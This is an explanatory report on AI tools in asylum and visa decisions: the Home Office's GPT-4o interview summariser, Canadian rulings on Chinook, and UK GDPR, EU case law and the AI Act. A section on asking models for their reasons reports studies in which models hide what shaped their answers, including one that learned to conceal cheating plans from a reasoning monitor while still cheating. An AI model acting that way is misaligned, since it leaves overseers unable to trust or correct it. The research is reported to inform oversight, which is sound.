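Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. Even a caseworker who read every page could miss a subtle distortion in the summary, particularly if they read the summary first and looked in the transcript for what it had led them to expect. Automation bias would make this more likely. The quality check does not cover the summary, so a reviewer could confirm that the caseworker had considered the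 transcript without seeing the summary that shaped how they read it.

The Home Office could test whether caseworkers notice omissions by giving them a transcript and a summary that leaves out one decisive fact in a training exercise, then counting how many mention the fact in their decisions. It could also withhold the summary until the caseworker has read the transcript once. The summary would still be useful as a refresher, and comparing the times would show how much of the 23-minute saving came from rereading.

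Ministers' broader claims about speed have little support so far. Open Rights Group found that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Staffing, policy and the number of claims also affect these figures, so they do not prove that the tools slowed decisions. A real saving of 23 minutes would also be hard to detect in a process that takes months.

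### Links, missing facts and the prompt

Interpretability can help here even if nobody understands how GPT-4o works internally. The most useful change would be to link every sentence in a summary to the transcript lines that support it. ACS could quote those lines in full, and an ordinary program could check that each quotation appears in the transcript. An invented criminal charge would then have no quotation to support it, and the aunt's words would appear beside the sentence that distorts them.

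A genuine quotation can still fail to support the sentence it accompanies, so someone has to read both. This takes seconds and avoids a search through 50 pages. Links would probably also save some of the time that pilot users complained of losing. The Home Office said in 2025 that it could revisit its decision to leave out links.

Links do much less about omissions. Two measures, precision and recall, show why:

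precision = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

recall = important facts in the summary / all important facts in the transcript

Suppose Ibrahim's transcript contains 40 important facts. The summary makes 30 statements, of which 29 are correct and each covers a different fact. Its precision is 29/30, or 97 per cent, but its recall is 29/40, or 73 per cent. Links would help the caseworker find the one unsupported statement but would not directly reveal the 11 missing facts.

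To find facts missing from a summary, the Home Office could have a separate program go through the transcript with a fixed list of questions, such as what the applicant fears, what incidents they describe, when each happened, and whether they explained any discrepancy. The program would then show the caseworker any answers that do not appear in the summary. It would be better to use a different model for this check, because the model that wrote the summary might overlook the same fact again. A cheaper option is to shade the parts of the transcript that the summary quotes. Much of the unshaded text would be routine, but a caseworker could see at a glance if the tool had used nothing from ten pages about a detention.

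Developers can also measure recall before they release a tool by writing fictional interviews that contain known facts and counting how many appear in the summaries. They could vary where a fact appears and how the applicant expresses it to learn whether ACS tends to omit facts mentioned late or hesitantly. Similar tests with interviews interpreted from Tigrinya and Arabic would help determine whether the tool serves speakers of one language worse than the other.

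The prompt influences which facts the model includes. An instruction to "list any inconsistencies" might produce Ibrahim's two dates without his explanation. Adding "and what the applicant said about them" would make the explanation much more likely to appear. Open Rights Group says that the Home Office has refused to release the prompt for ACS. If the department fears that applicants would exploit this information, it could still show the prompt to judges and inspectors.

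The same transcript and prompt can produce a different summary after the supplier updates the model, and sometimes from one run to the next. If the department kept the prompt and the exact model version with the summary, an expert could run Ibrahim's transcript 50 times to see how often the calendar is left out.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A caseworker could simply ask GPT-4o why it left out the calendar, but the fluency of its answer would not be evidence that the answer is correct. The model might reply that the detail seemed minor. That could be right, but the model keeps no record of its reasons and would write this answer the same way it wrote the summary.

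Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Similarly, an asylum tool might describe an applicant's account as doubtful partly because of the applicant's nationality, but mention only the dates in the account.

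Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models on ordinary questions without planted hints. The researchers asked models to compare two things, asked again with the order reversed, and measured how often the models gave contradictory answers and justified both. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 0.49 per cent for the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT, and lower still for some reasoning models. The evaluation organisation METR found that when a hint was so complicated that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed that the model had used it. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, but a model may not need it to form an impression that someone sounds unreliable.

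Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning showed plans to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave those plans out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. If a department trained a summariser never to mention nationality in its reasoning, the tool might still use nationality without mentioning it. Changing the nationality in a transcript and running the tool again would test for this better than reading its reasoning.

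The alternative is to examine the model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced parts of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did. The researchers also had access to the internals of their company's model, whereas the Home Office uses GPT-4o through a cloud service that returns text and would need the supplier's help to examine it this way.

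Nobody can currently give a court a complete account of why GPT-4o omitted a particular sentence. A department can still show what the applicant said and what the tool wrote, and test how often the two differ. This would help Ibrahim more than an explanation of the omission, and it doesn't require any scientific advances.

### Copilot in the immigration tribunals

If Ibrahim appeals, the judge may also use AI. Caseworkers may not use Copilot for decisions, but Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that a restricted version has official approval in the immigration tribunals. Training materials encourage judges to use it to outline cases, index and summarise the evidence, build timelines and list the issues in dispute. They can put that list into a template for the decision. The tool is attractive because the tribunals have a record backlog of 104,400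 asylum appeals and judges must deliver their decisions within two weeks of a hearing.

Judges are not allowed to use Copilot to analyse evidence, and they remain solely responsible for their rulings. The courts service says that the tool is used mainly to transcribe decisions that judges dictate, and that it is not used to weigh evidence or arguments. AI experts and barristers have warned that current models are unreliable and need close monitoring.

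Preparation and analysis are harder to separate than the rule implies, because listing the disputed issues requires judging what matters in the case. If Copilot listed Ibrahim's arrest date but not the separate question of whether all party members are at risk, the judge might prepare for only half of his appeal. His lawyer could raise the missing issue at the hearing, but an applicant without a lawyer might not know that it was missing.

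Judges may also use Copilot to check a draft decision against summaries of the evidence and submissions, and to identify anything the draft does not address. This is one of the better uses of a language model, because the judge can verify each suggestion and ignore the bad ones. But if the summary of the evidence omits Ibrahim's explanation, the check cannot show that the draft ignores it. Checking the draft against the full documents would avoid this problem.

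## What judges require when software shaped a decision

In judicial review, a judge who finds a refusal unlawful usually cannot grant the visa or refugee status instead. The court checks whether the official used a fair procedure, stayed within the law and reached a reasonable decision. It does not decide the claim afresh, as the tribunal would in Ibrahim's appeal. An applicant who wins normally gets a new decision from a different official, who may refuse again for better reasons.

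Canadian courts have issued a series of rulings on immigration software. Nearly all concern Chinook, the spreadsheet tool that officers use to view and process visa applications.

### The Vavilov standard

The Supreme Court of Canada set the current test in *Vavilov* (2019), a case about an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of the Canadian-born son of two Russian spies. Judges start from an official's written reasons and ask whether they show "justification, transparency and intelligibility". The reasons must fit the evidence and the law, a reader must be able to see how the official reached the result, and the reasoning must, in the Court's phrase, "add up".

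The test favours the government. The applicant must prove that the decision was unreasonable, and a minor flaw is not enough. Judges also may not reweigh the evidence except in unusual circumstances. They are stricter about procedure, where they decide for themselves whether the official acted fairly.

Transparency in this test concerns the reasons. A refusal can meet it even if the applicant never learns which software the officer used.

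### A work permit for a lift business

Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, wanted a work permit to start a lift and escalator company in British Columbia. An officer in Ankara refused his application. The officer noted that his business plan forecast profits of more than $540,000 in the first year without evidence of any clients, and included rent for an office but not for a warehouse. Haghshenas argued that the decision relied on AI, in the form of Chinook, and could not be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

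In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the Federal Court dismissed Haghshenas's case. Justice Henry Brown found that an officer, not software, had made the decision. He accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, though the immigration department (IRCC) denies that Chinook uses AI at all. Brown thought the use of AI irrelevant because a reasonable decision should stand, and to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

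Brown also held that officers owe visa applicants little procedural fairness. Earlier judges had reasoned that foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada and that many can apply again. That reasoning fits Ibrahim's cousin and her wedding visa better than Ibrahim, who might not live to make another claim after a wrong decision. Lawyers should therefore be cautious about using *Haghshenas* to decide what a refugee claimant is entitled to know about a tool.

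### Mehrara wins, but not because of Chinook

Fatemah Mehrara, also from Iran, had a place on a management course at a Canadian university. She had trained in chemical engineering and run a production workshop until the pandemic halted it, and she explained in her study plan how the course would help her start another. An officer refused visas to her and her son. The officer thought that travelling with her son weakened her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there. The officer also saw no "logical progression" in her studies and career. According to the notes, the officer had used "Chinook 3+", a version that also offers ready-made reasons for refusal.

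In *Mehrara v Canada*, the Federal Court (2024) set both refusals aside. Justice Michael Battista found that the officer had not explained why leaving her husband behind gave Mehrara too little reason to return, or why her detailed plan made no sense. She won because of these ordinary failures of reasoning and did not have to prove anything about the software.

Her arguments about Chinook all failed. Her lawyers claimed that it had kept the officer from exercising independent judgment, known as fettering discretion. They relied on the officer's failure to produce the user manuals, the similarity between the officer's sworn statement and another officer's, and their own calculation of how much time the officer had for the file. Battista called this speculative.

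The lawyers also asked the court to drop, for all cases processed with Chinook, the presumption that the officer considered all the evidence. Battista kept the presumption but said an applicant can overcome it by showing that the reasons leave out important evidence. The applicant does not need the officer's whole file to do this.

### Working notes, risk indicators and the court record

When someone challenges a decision in the Federal Court, IRCC must supply the relevant documents it holds. Mehrara's lawyers argued that the record was incomplete because it lacked the officer's working notes, any risk indicators and the Chinook spreadsheet. The lawyers had not asked the court to order IRCC to produce this material because IRCC deletes it every day.

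Battista decided what was relevant by identifying the central issue, a mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons. The court could judge that mismatch from the evidence and the reasons alone.

He treated the working notes, which a user manual compares to a "post-it note", as reminders. The officer's final notes replace them. He thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts examined every thought an officer had along the way, including reasons the officer dropped. This is sensible as a general rule, but if an officer noted "invitation looks fake" and then refused the cousin for weak family ties, the working note would be the best evidence that the stated reason was not the real one.

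Risk indicators are warnings about trends the department has detected. In evidence for Mehrara, the immigration lawyer Will Tao described a tool that scans incoming applications for patterns found in past cases with bad outcomes, such as those in which the applicant had lied. A risk officer then decides whether to investigate. Battista accepted that such a system could introduce bias, but there was also evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between the tool and the indicators officers see. The indicators were irrelevant in this case because Mehrara's file had none. The entry in the permanent record was "N/A", and the officer testified that she did not know what risk indicators were.

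Everything in the spreadsheet except the working notes was also in the department's main case system, so Battista saw no need for a separate copy.

The judge said the result could be different if an applicant did have a flag, and warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* describes an earlier, more cautious ruling, *Ocran* (2022), in which the court left open whether missing spreadsheets made the record deficient. If the cousin's notes showed a risk indicator, her lawyer could argue that the officer had relied on outside information and that the court needed to see it.

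### How much evidence of a tool's influence

General suspicion about Chinook did not persuade the court in two later cases. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), a woman argued that the officer had decided too quickly and had given her whole family similar reasons, which suggested that software had done the officer's work. The judge replied that the family had submitted the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), a man who had failed to persuade an officer that he would leave Canada made a similar complaint, without any evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court said that using Chinook does not "in itself and without clear evidence" make a decision unfair or unreasonable.

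The cases are more consistent with a simple rule that the applicant must link the tool to a particular mistake than with a new "clear evidence" standard of proof. An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests that such a standard may be emerging and that applicants may need to hire technical experts, but this probably reads too much into the phrase. The court had already found no evidence that the officer used the tool, so it did not have to decide how strong such evidence must be.

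Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, describe three rulings from 2023 that fit this rule. Raja lost because he could not show that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything. Safarian won after receiving largely stock reasons that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge found the reasons illogical but did not object to stock phrases as such. Khosravi won because the officer had not properly addressed her study plan. The judge in her case observed that a tool that gives an officer a truncated view of an application may lead to an unreasonable decision.

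Critics also fear a "truncated view" from AI summaries. Suppose a Canadian officer refused Ibrahim because of his conflicting dates and did not mention the calendar. His lawyer could compare the transcript with the refusal to show that the officer had ignored an important explanation. Ibrahim could win without knowing that a summary existed. But the new decision-maker might use the same tool, so his lawyer should repeat the explanation in writing.

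### An influence the applicant cannot see

The main objection to these rulings, which Karas (2026) sets out in *AI and accountability*, is that applicants have to show how a tool affected their case but often cannot get the information to do so. The department holds that information and, with Chinook, deletes some of it.

*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog Administrative Law Matters, reaches a similar conclusion about *Mehrara*. The department need not tell the court more unless the reasons themselves suggest that officials used a tool in a way that could make the decision unfair or unreasonable. The post connects this to a general rule that protects officials' internal deliberations. It advises people who distrust these tools to focus on access-to-information requests and new legislation.

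According to Battista's judgment, an applicant can ask the court to order the department to produce documents. If they no longer exist, the judge can consider their absence when deciding whether the department has justified its decision. Battista quoted another judge's warning that an official who improperly withholds the material behind a decision may shield the decision from review. Lawyers can also question the officer under oath, as Mehrara's did. Most applicants do not need to prove that the tool influenced the decision, because they can win by challenging the reasons given for it.

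This reply works when the officer has left out something important, but not when a tool changes the result and the reasons still look acceptable. Suppose officers refuse 30 of 100 applications that carry a risk flag, but would have refused only 10 without the flags. All 30 refusal letters might say that the applicant had never travelled and had weak ties at home, which could be true and a lawful ground for refusal. Twenty people would have been refused visas because of the flag, but a judge who read any one letter would find nothing wrong with it.

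Courts could do more about this by expecting the department to keep any flag, score or summary for as long as the applicant can bring a challenge. They would not need to examine every officer's thoughts. Battista came close to saying that the department should keep these records, but his comment on deletion was advice, not an order.

Canadian judges already demand more openness from lawyers than from officers. Karas describes *Hussein* (2025), in which an immigration lawyer relied on an AI research tool that invented cases, and did not admit using it until the court had asked several times. The court accepted AI as a legitimate tool but held that lawyers must disclose its use and check its output. An officer has no equivalent duty to tell the applicant about using such a tool. The difference has some justification, since a lawyer's false citation misleads the court directly, but an official's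 failure to disclose a tool can also mislead the court about how the decision was made.

### Invented authorities in 2026

*Horvath v Canada*, a ruling from November 2026, shows how a court can deal with an unexplained error in a refugee case. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, describes the case of a man who had lived in Canada as a refugee since 2016. The government learned that Hungary had convicted him of harassing a former partner. He said he had known nothing of the charge and that his former police force had invented it. Canada's refugee tribunal took away his status in 2024.

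The Refugee Convention excludes people who committed a "serious non-political crime" before they arrived, so the case depended on whether harassment was serious enough. The tribunal quoted a Federal Court ruling as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" that it was. Justice Angus Grant could find no such passage in any of the court's rulings. He would have overlooked a missing reference to a real case, but the tribunal had presented this quotation as settling the central question. He found other errors too, and sent the case back.

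Nobody argued that AI had written the passage. The man's own lawyer blames carelessness, and the tribunal says it tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. Grant called the origin of the quotation "completely unclear" and did not need to establish it, so the result would presumably have been the same if a chatbot had made it up.

In an April 2026 case outside immigration, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in a healthcare dispute because he had relied on cases that a generative AI tool invented, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). The law firm Fasken explains that the court regarded this as an improper delegation of the arbitrator's authority, since the parties are entitled to genuine reasons. The court added that AI use alone does not justify annulment, especially if it is minimal or concerns a side issue. The ruling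 goes further than the Chinook cases because the judge objected to how the arbitrator had reached his decision, not only to the errors in it. But the judge had much better evidence of AI use than visa applicants usually have.

### The barristers' case against the British tools

The fullest legal analysis of the British tools is an opinion dated 22 February 2026, which the campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. No opponent tested it in court, and no judge has to follow it. *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making*, a summary from Jackson's own chambers, Doughty Street, describes the tools as "at significant risk of being unlawful". That is weaker than finding them unlawful, and much of the opinion depends on information the Home Office has not released.

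The Home Office's published answer predates the opinion. In response to a 2025 freedom of information request, it said that ACS, which summarises interviews, is an additional aid and does not remove the requirement to review the full transcript. It gave the same reason for not telling applicants about the tool. Ministers have since repeated to Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

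The barristers first apply the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1970s dispute over a council's schools, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide. Courts normally let a department choose how to inquire unless its choice is unreasonable, but the barristers think judges would be stricter here because asylum concerns "the most fundamental of rights". Open Rights Group's lawyers think the Home Office should have measured how often both tools make errors and checked whether they worsen decisions, whether they are biased, and whether something simpler would save as much time. They also think the Home Office should keep monitoring the tools.

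The Home Office has done part of this. It has run pilots, compared the quality of decisions and checked some live summaries. A judge could well find that enough for a small-scale release. APS, the policy search tool, is harder to defend because the Home Office asked pilot users how confident they were in its accuracy but did not report an error rate. The barristers also found no sign that the department had considered cheaper options, such as an index showing where a transcript mentions torture, or clearer headings in its country notes.

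Their next argument is that the summary left out relevant evidence. English law requires the official to consider the important evidence personally, so it is not enough that a tool processed Ibrahim's explanation before leaving it out. If the caseworker also read the transcript, the argument fails. A court would therefore want to know whether the department's instruction to read everything appears in the guidance caseworkers use, and whether they follow it. A log showing that someone opened a 50-page transcript for two minutes would be strong evidence that they had not read it properly.

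A mistake of fact may be easier for an applicant to prove. In *E v Home Secretary* (2004), the Court of Appeal allowed judges to intervene if the official was mistaken about an existing fact, the true position was uncontentious and could be verified, neither the claimant nor their advisers caused the mistake, and the mistake played a material part in the official's reasoning. Suppose the official wrote in the refusal letter that Ibrahim "gave no explanation" for the two dates. The recording would prove that Ibrahim did, and the letter would show that the point mattered. He would not have to show that ACS caused the mistake. But if the official wrote only that Ibrahim's account was "not credible", there would be no simple fact to verify.

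### Whether fairness requires disclosure

The barristers' boldest claim is that applicants have a common law right to know that AI is being used and how, and to receive the text it produces. They think the current practice of not telling applicants is probably unlawful, particularly for ACS, because applicants can easily correct a summary of their own words.

This isn't explicit in any statute, so a court would have to extend existing principles. One encouraging case they cite is a 2008 Court of Appeal decision on how NICE, the body that assesses medicines for the health service, reached its guidance on an Alzheimer's drug. NICE had let the manufacturer, Eisai, see a read-only version of the spreadsheet behind its calculations. The court held that fairness required a working version, so that Eisai could test the model and respond. Ibrahim would be asking for much less than a working model,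 and he has more at stake than a drug company.

The government could reply that NICE relied on a figure produced by Eisai's spreadsheet, while a caseworker may treat a summary only as a reminder. It could also compare the summary to officials' working notes, which they do not normally disclose, and *Mehrara* gives that comparison some support. The comparison is weaker for ACS because a summary may determine what the caseworker notices in the evidence, whereas a working note records what the officer thought after seeing it.

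Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and forbids states from sending people to places where they face a real risk of it. The state must examine that risk independently and rigorously. The barristers conclude that letting AI decide asylum claims would breach this duty, but that using it as an aid would not necessarily do so. If an AI tool often misinformed caseworkers and there were not enough safeguards, the examination would be unlikely to count as rigorous.

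People who have a full appeal will find this argument hard to win because, as the barristers acknowledge, a tribunal that examines the facts afresh is itself a safeguard. The argument is stronger for claimants who have no right of appeal.

The government's AI Playbook, published in 2025, may help on several of these points. It tells departments to be open about where they use AI and to have people validate high-risk decisions. The barristers do not think claimants could enforce the Playbook directly as a policy that binds the Home Office, but they expect judges to consult it when deciding what a reasonable and fair department would have done.

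### Bridges and the duty to look for bias

A court has already ruled against a public body's use of AI, partly for breaching the equality duty. This duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for scanning the faces of passers-by and comparing them with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal found in his favour because the rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras, the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and the force had not met its equality duty.

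The police force broke the law because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, although nobody had proved that it was. The supplier would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that it did not release the police from their duty. An officer checked each match before acting on it, but the court considered this insufficient because people also make mistakes in identifying faces. The judges accepted that the duty concerns "process and not outcome" but still considered it important, because good processes lead to better decisions and help make authorities accountable.

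The Home Office has used similar arguments about its asylum tools. It relies on a caseworker to make the decision, and it told Open Rights Group that training data is "proprietary information of the organisations who created them". After *Bridges*, neither point would excuse a failure to test for bias. The department could test the summaries for differences between languages without seeing the training data.

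The department has a better defence than the police had, because it carried out an equality assessment and some limited testing for the pilots. Its refusal to publish the assessment does not in itself breach the duty, which is to consider equality properly. The barristers therefore say only that they "cannot be satisfied" that it complied. Equality law also contains exceptions for immigration, so a difference between nationalities would not automatically be unlawful. In court, the department would have to show what it knew when it gave ACS to every caseworker and what it has done since to fill the gaps in that knowledge.

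*Bridges* also shows that a successful legal challenge may not end a technology's use. The court declared the police force's use of the cameras unlawful but did not ban the technology, and the force could use it again once it had better rules and evidence.

### What asylum judges have yet to decide

The barristers expected all these public law questions to reach the courts "in due course". Asylum and immigration rulings in 2026 have dealt with related problems. EIN reports that the Upper Tribunal sternly warned lawyers about AI after two judicial review applications cited cases that did not exist. The Moroccan woman's case concerned a country note that probably never existed, which is an error whether a person or a program invented it. Neither ruling settles whether caseworkers may rely on an AI summary or whether applicants are entitled to see it.

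A good test case would have a claimant, preferably one with no right of appeal, whose transcript contains a decisive fact that both the summary and the refusal letter omit. The claimant would need a copy of the summary to compare it with the transcript. The Home Office does not volunteer one, so a request for personal data may be the most promising way to get it.

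## Rights to information in data protection law and the EU AI Act

If Ibrahim asks the Home Office for his summary, he relies on the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the version of the EU's main privacy law that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Article 15 of both the UK and EU versions entitles people to learn whether an organisation holds data about them, why it uses the data and who receives it, and to obtain a copy. This right applies whether or not the organisation uses AI.

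A summary of Ibrahim's interview consists almost entirely of information about him. In *YS and others* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered notes in which Dutch officials had analysed residence permit applications. It held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. On that reasoning, Ibrahim should receive the text that describes his account, though perhaps not a caseworker's comments on the law.

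British law lets the Home Office withhold data if disclosure would probably prejudice effective immigration control. It has to consider this case by case, and it would struggle to justify withholding a summary of Ibrahim's own recorded words. The deadlines are a bigger problem, because the Home Office has a month to reply to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex, while Ibrahim has 14 days to appeal. His lawyer should ask for the summary soon after the interview.

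### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides safeguards. Most asylum claims contain sensitive data, such as information about religion, health or political opinions. To base such a decision on sensitive data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

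In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice weakened an argument that governments can make, that their decisions are not solely automated because a caseworker signs every refusal. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank refused to lend to her. The agency argued that only the bank had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how the agency had calculated the score, and the agency had not refused the loan.

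If an EU country scored visa applicants and officers refused 97 of every 100 people with a low score, a court would probably treat the score as the decision. It probably would not if officers read the files and refused only 40. The Court of Justice set no percentage in *SCHUFA*, and that case concerned two separate companies, whereas an immigration department may both calculate the score and decide the case. But the Court's reasoning about the score's influence on the decision should still apply. The best evidence of that influence would be the department's record of how often officers depart from the score.

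The *SCHUFA* ruling would help Ibrahim's cousin more than Ibrahim, because a summary doesn't rank Ibrahim or recommend an outcome. If the ruling applied, the state would have to explain the score and would also need a law that authorised the automated decision and protected the applicant.

### What "meaningful information" must contain

For automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The person is entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a counterfactual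 explanation, which says how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

In the hypothetical example where a predictor gave Ibrahim a 0.45 chance of a grant, the department would have to tell him that the predictor used his nationality, his party letter and the officer assigned to his file. It could add that, with the same nationality and letter, his average score across officers would have been 0.65, which is above the cut-off. A plausible explanation would not meet the standard if it didn't describe what the system actually did.

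Under the ruling, a company that says an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A department that bought a scoring tool therefore could not refuse every request by citing its supplier's trade secrets.

### Opaque models and the right to a remedy

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged a law on airline passenger data. Police in EU countries compare bookings with "pre-determined criteria" to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Court of Justice held that this wording rules out machine-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human review. It added that the opacity of AI could make it impossible to understand why a program had picked someone out, which could deprive that person of an effective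 remedy in court.

Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, though they need not see the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. The passenger must also be able to examine them, unless this would threaten state security.

The ruling does not ban all machine learning at the border. The Court was interpreting one directive, and a model's criteria stay fixed if developers train it once and then leave it unchanged. The reasoning about remedies applies more widely, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy in asylum and visa cases too. A state would struggle to defend flagging the cousin as a risk if it could not tell a judge why. Ibrahim's summary would be easier to defend, because a judge with the transcript can see that the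 calendar is missing without knowing why the model left it out.

### How Britain's 2025 Act differs

EU law forbids significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless an exception applies. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts this ban for most such decisions, provided the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

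A prohibition similar to the EU's still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. Ibrahim's claim concerns his political opinions, so he keeps most of the old protection. His cousin's bank statement, job letter and travel history are not sensitive data, so data protection law would let the Home Office refuse her visa automatically and offer human review afterwards. The argument for this approach is that prompt review by someone who reads the file may protect her better than a hurried official who approves every refusal. But she would have to know about the review and ask for it.

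Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A caseworker who signed refusals without looking at the files would therefore not be meaningfully involved. Organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling when they judge whether involvement is meaningful, which brings the British test closer to *SCHUFA*. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA*, *Dun & Bradstreet* and *Ligue des droits humains*, but they don't have to follow them, because all three came after Brexit.

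### The AI Act's list of migration uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates tools according to their purpose. It does not bind the Home Office, so suppose that Ibrahim had claimed asylum in an EU country that used similar software. Point 7 of Annex III lists four uses by migration authorities as high-risk, which means that they are subject to extra duties:

- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing a risk that a person poses, such as irregular migration
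- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by checking travel documents.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of how the Commission would apply this list. They classify visa risk scores as high-risk, along with software that infers an asylum seeker's origin from speech, if officials use the software's result to assess the claim. Lie detectors used at the border are also high-risk but not banned as such.

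The AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a tool that just follows rules written by staff, such as Britain's IPIC, would probably fall outside it. An AI system might find that many people on a certain route overstay, and a simple rule might then flag every named traveller on that route. Neither part would be high-risk if used separately, but under its guidelines the Commission would treat the combination as one high-risk system.

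The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and had not issued a final version by early December. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission promised one by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

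### Why a human decision-maker is not enough

According to the European Commission, having an official take every decision does not stop a tool from being high-risk. The category depends on what the tool is for. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. If oversight also removed a system from the category, a department could escape all the other requirements by meeting that one.

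This differs significantly from Article 22 of the GDPR, under which meaningful human involvement can exempt a decision from the rule. In discussing lie detectors, the Commission cites automation bias as a reason for the stricter approach.

The official's role may still affect whether an exemption applies. If a clerk checks an automatic transcript against the recording before anyone uses it, this helps show that the software only does preparatory work. A general instruction that "a human must decide" would not be enough.

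### The exemption and its profiling exception

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a tool on the Annex III list if it does not materially influence decisions. The tool must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a decision
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
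- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing a file.

The provider assesses whether the tool qualifies, and must document and register that assessment. The provider is whoever develops the tool, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An asylum authority that builds a summariser around a commercial language model may therefore assess its own tool.

A tool that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically using someone's personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. Predicting whether Ibrahim's cousin will overstay is profiling, but putting Ibrahim's documents in a folder marked "identity" is not.

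The exemption also depends on how the authority combines its tools. If a summariser is one function of an assistant that also flags doubtful statements, the European Commission would classify the whole assistant as high-risk. If the summariser runs as a separate tool, the authority can assess it separately, provided that the summariser and the flagging tool do not jointly influence the decision.

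### Classifying three asylum tools

All three tools below can help officials examine a claim. The European Commission counts early steps, such as analysing interviews or country information, as part of that examination if they are relevant to the decision. The main question is therefore whether each tool qualifies for the exemption.

| Tool | Probably exempt if it | High-risk if it |
|---|---|---|
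| Interview summariser | Writes neutral summaries for the file | Judges credibility, applies the law to the account or recommends a next step |
| Policy search tool | Finds general law, guidance or country information | Uses the applicant's account to challenge evidence or set priorities |
| Translation tool | Translates what the applicant said | Adds comments on truthfulness or on what matters in the claim |

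The draft lists neutral summaries as preparatory work, so a tool like the Home Office's ACS would probably be exempt if its provider intended it only to condense interviews. It would lose the exemption if it added anything the applicant had not said. An invented criminal charge could therefore count against the exemption, but the draft does not mention leaving out the calendar.

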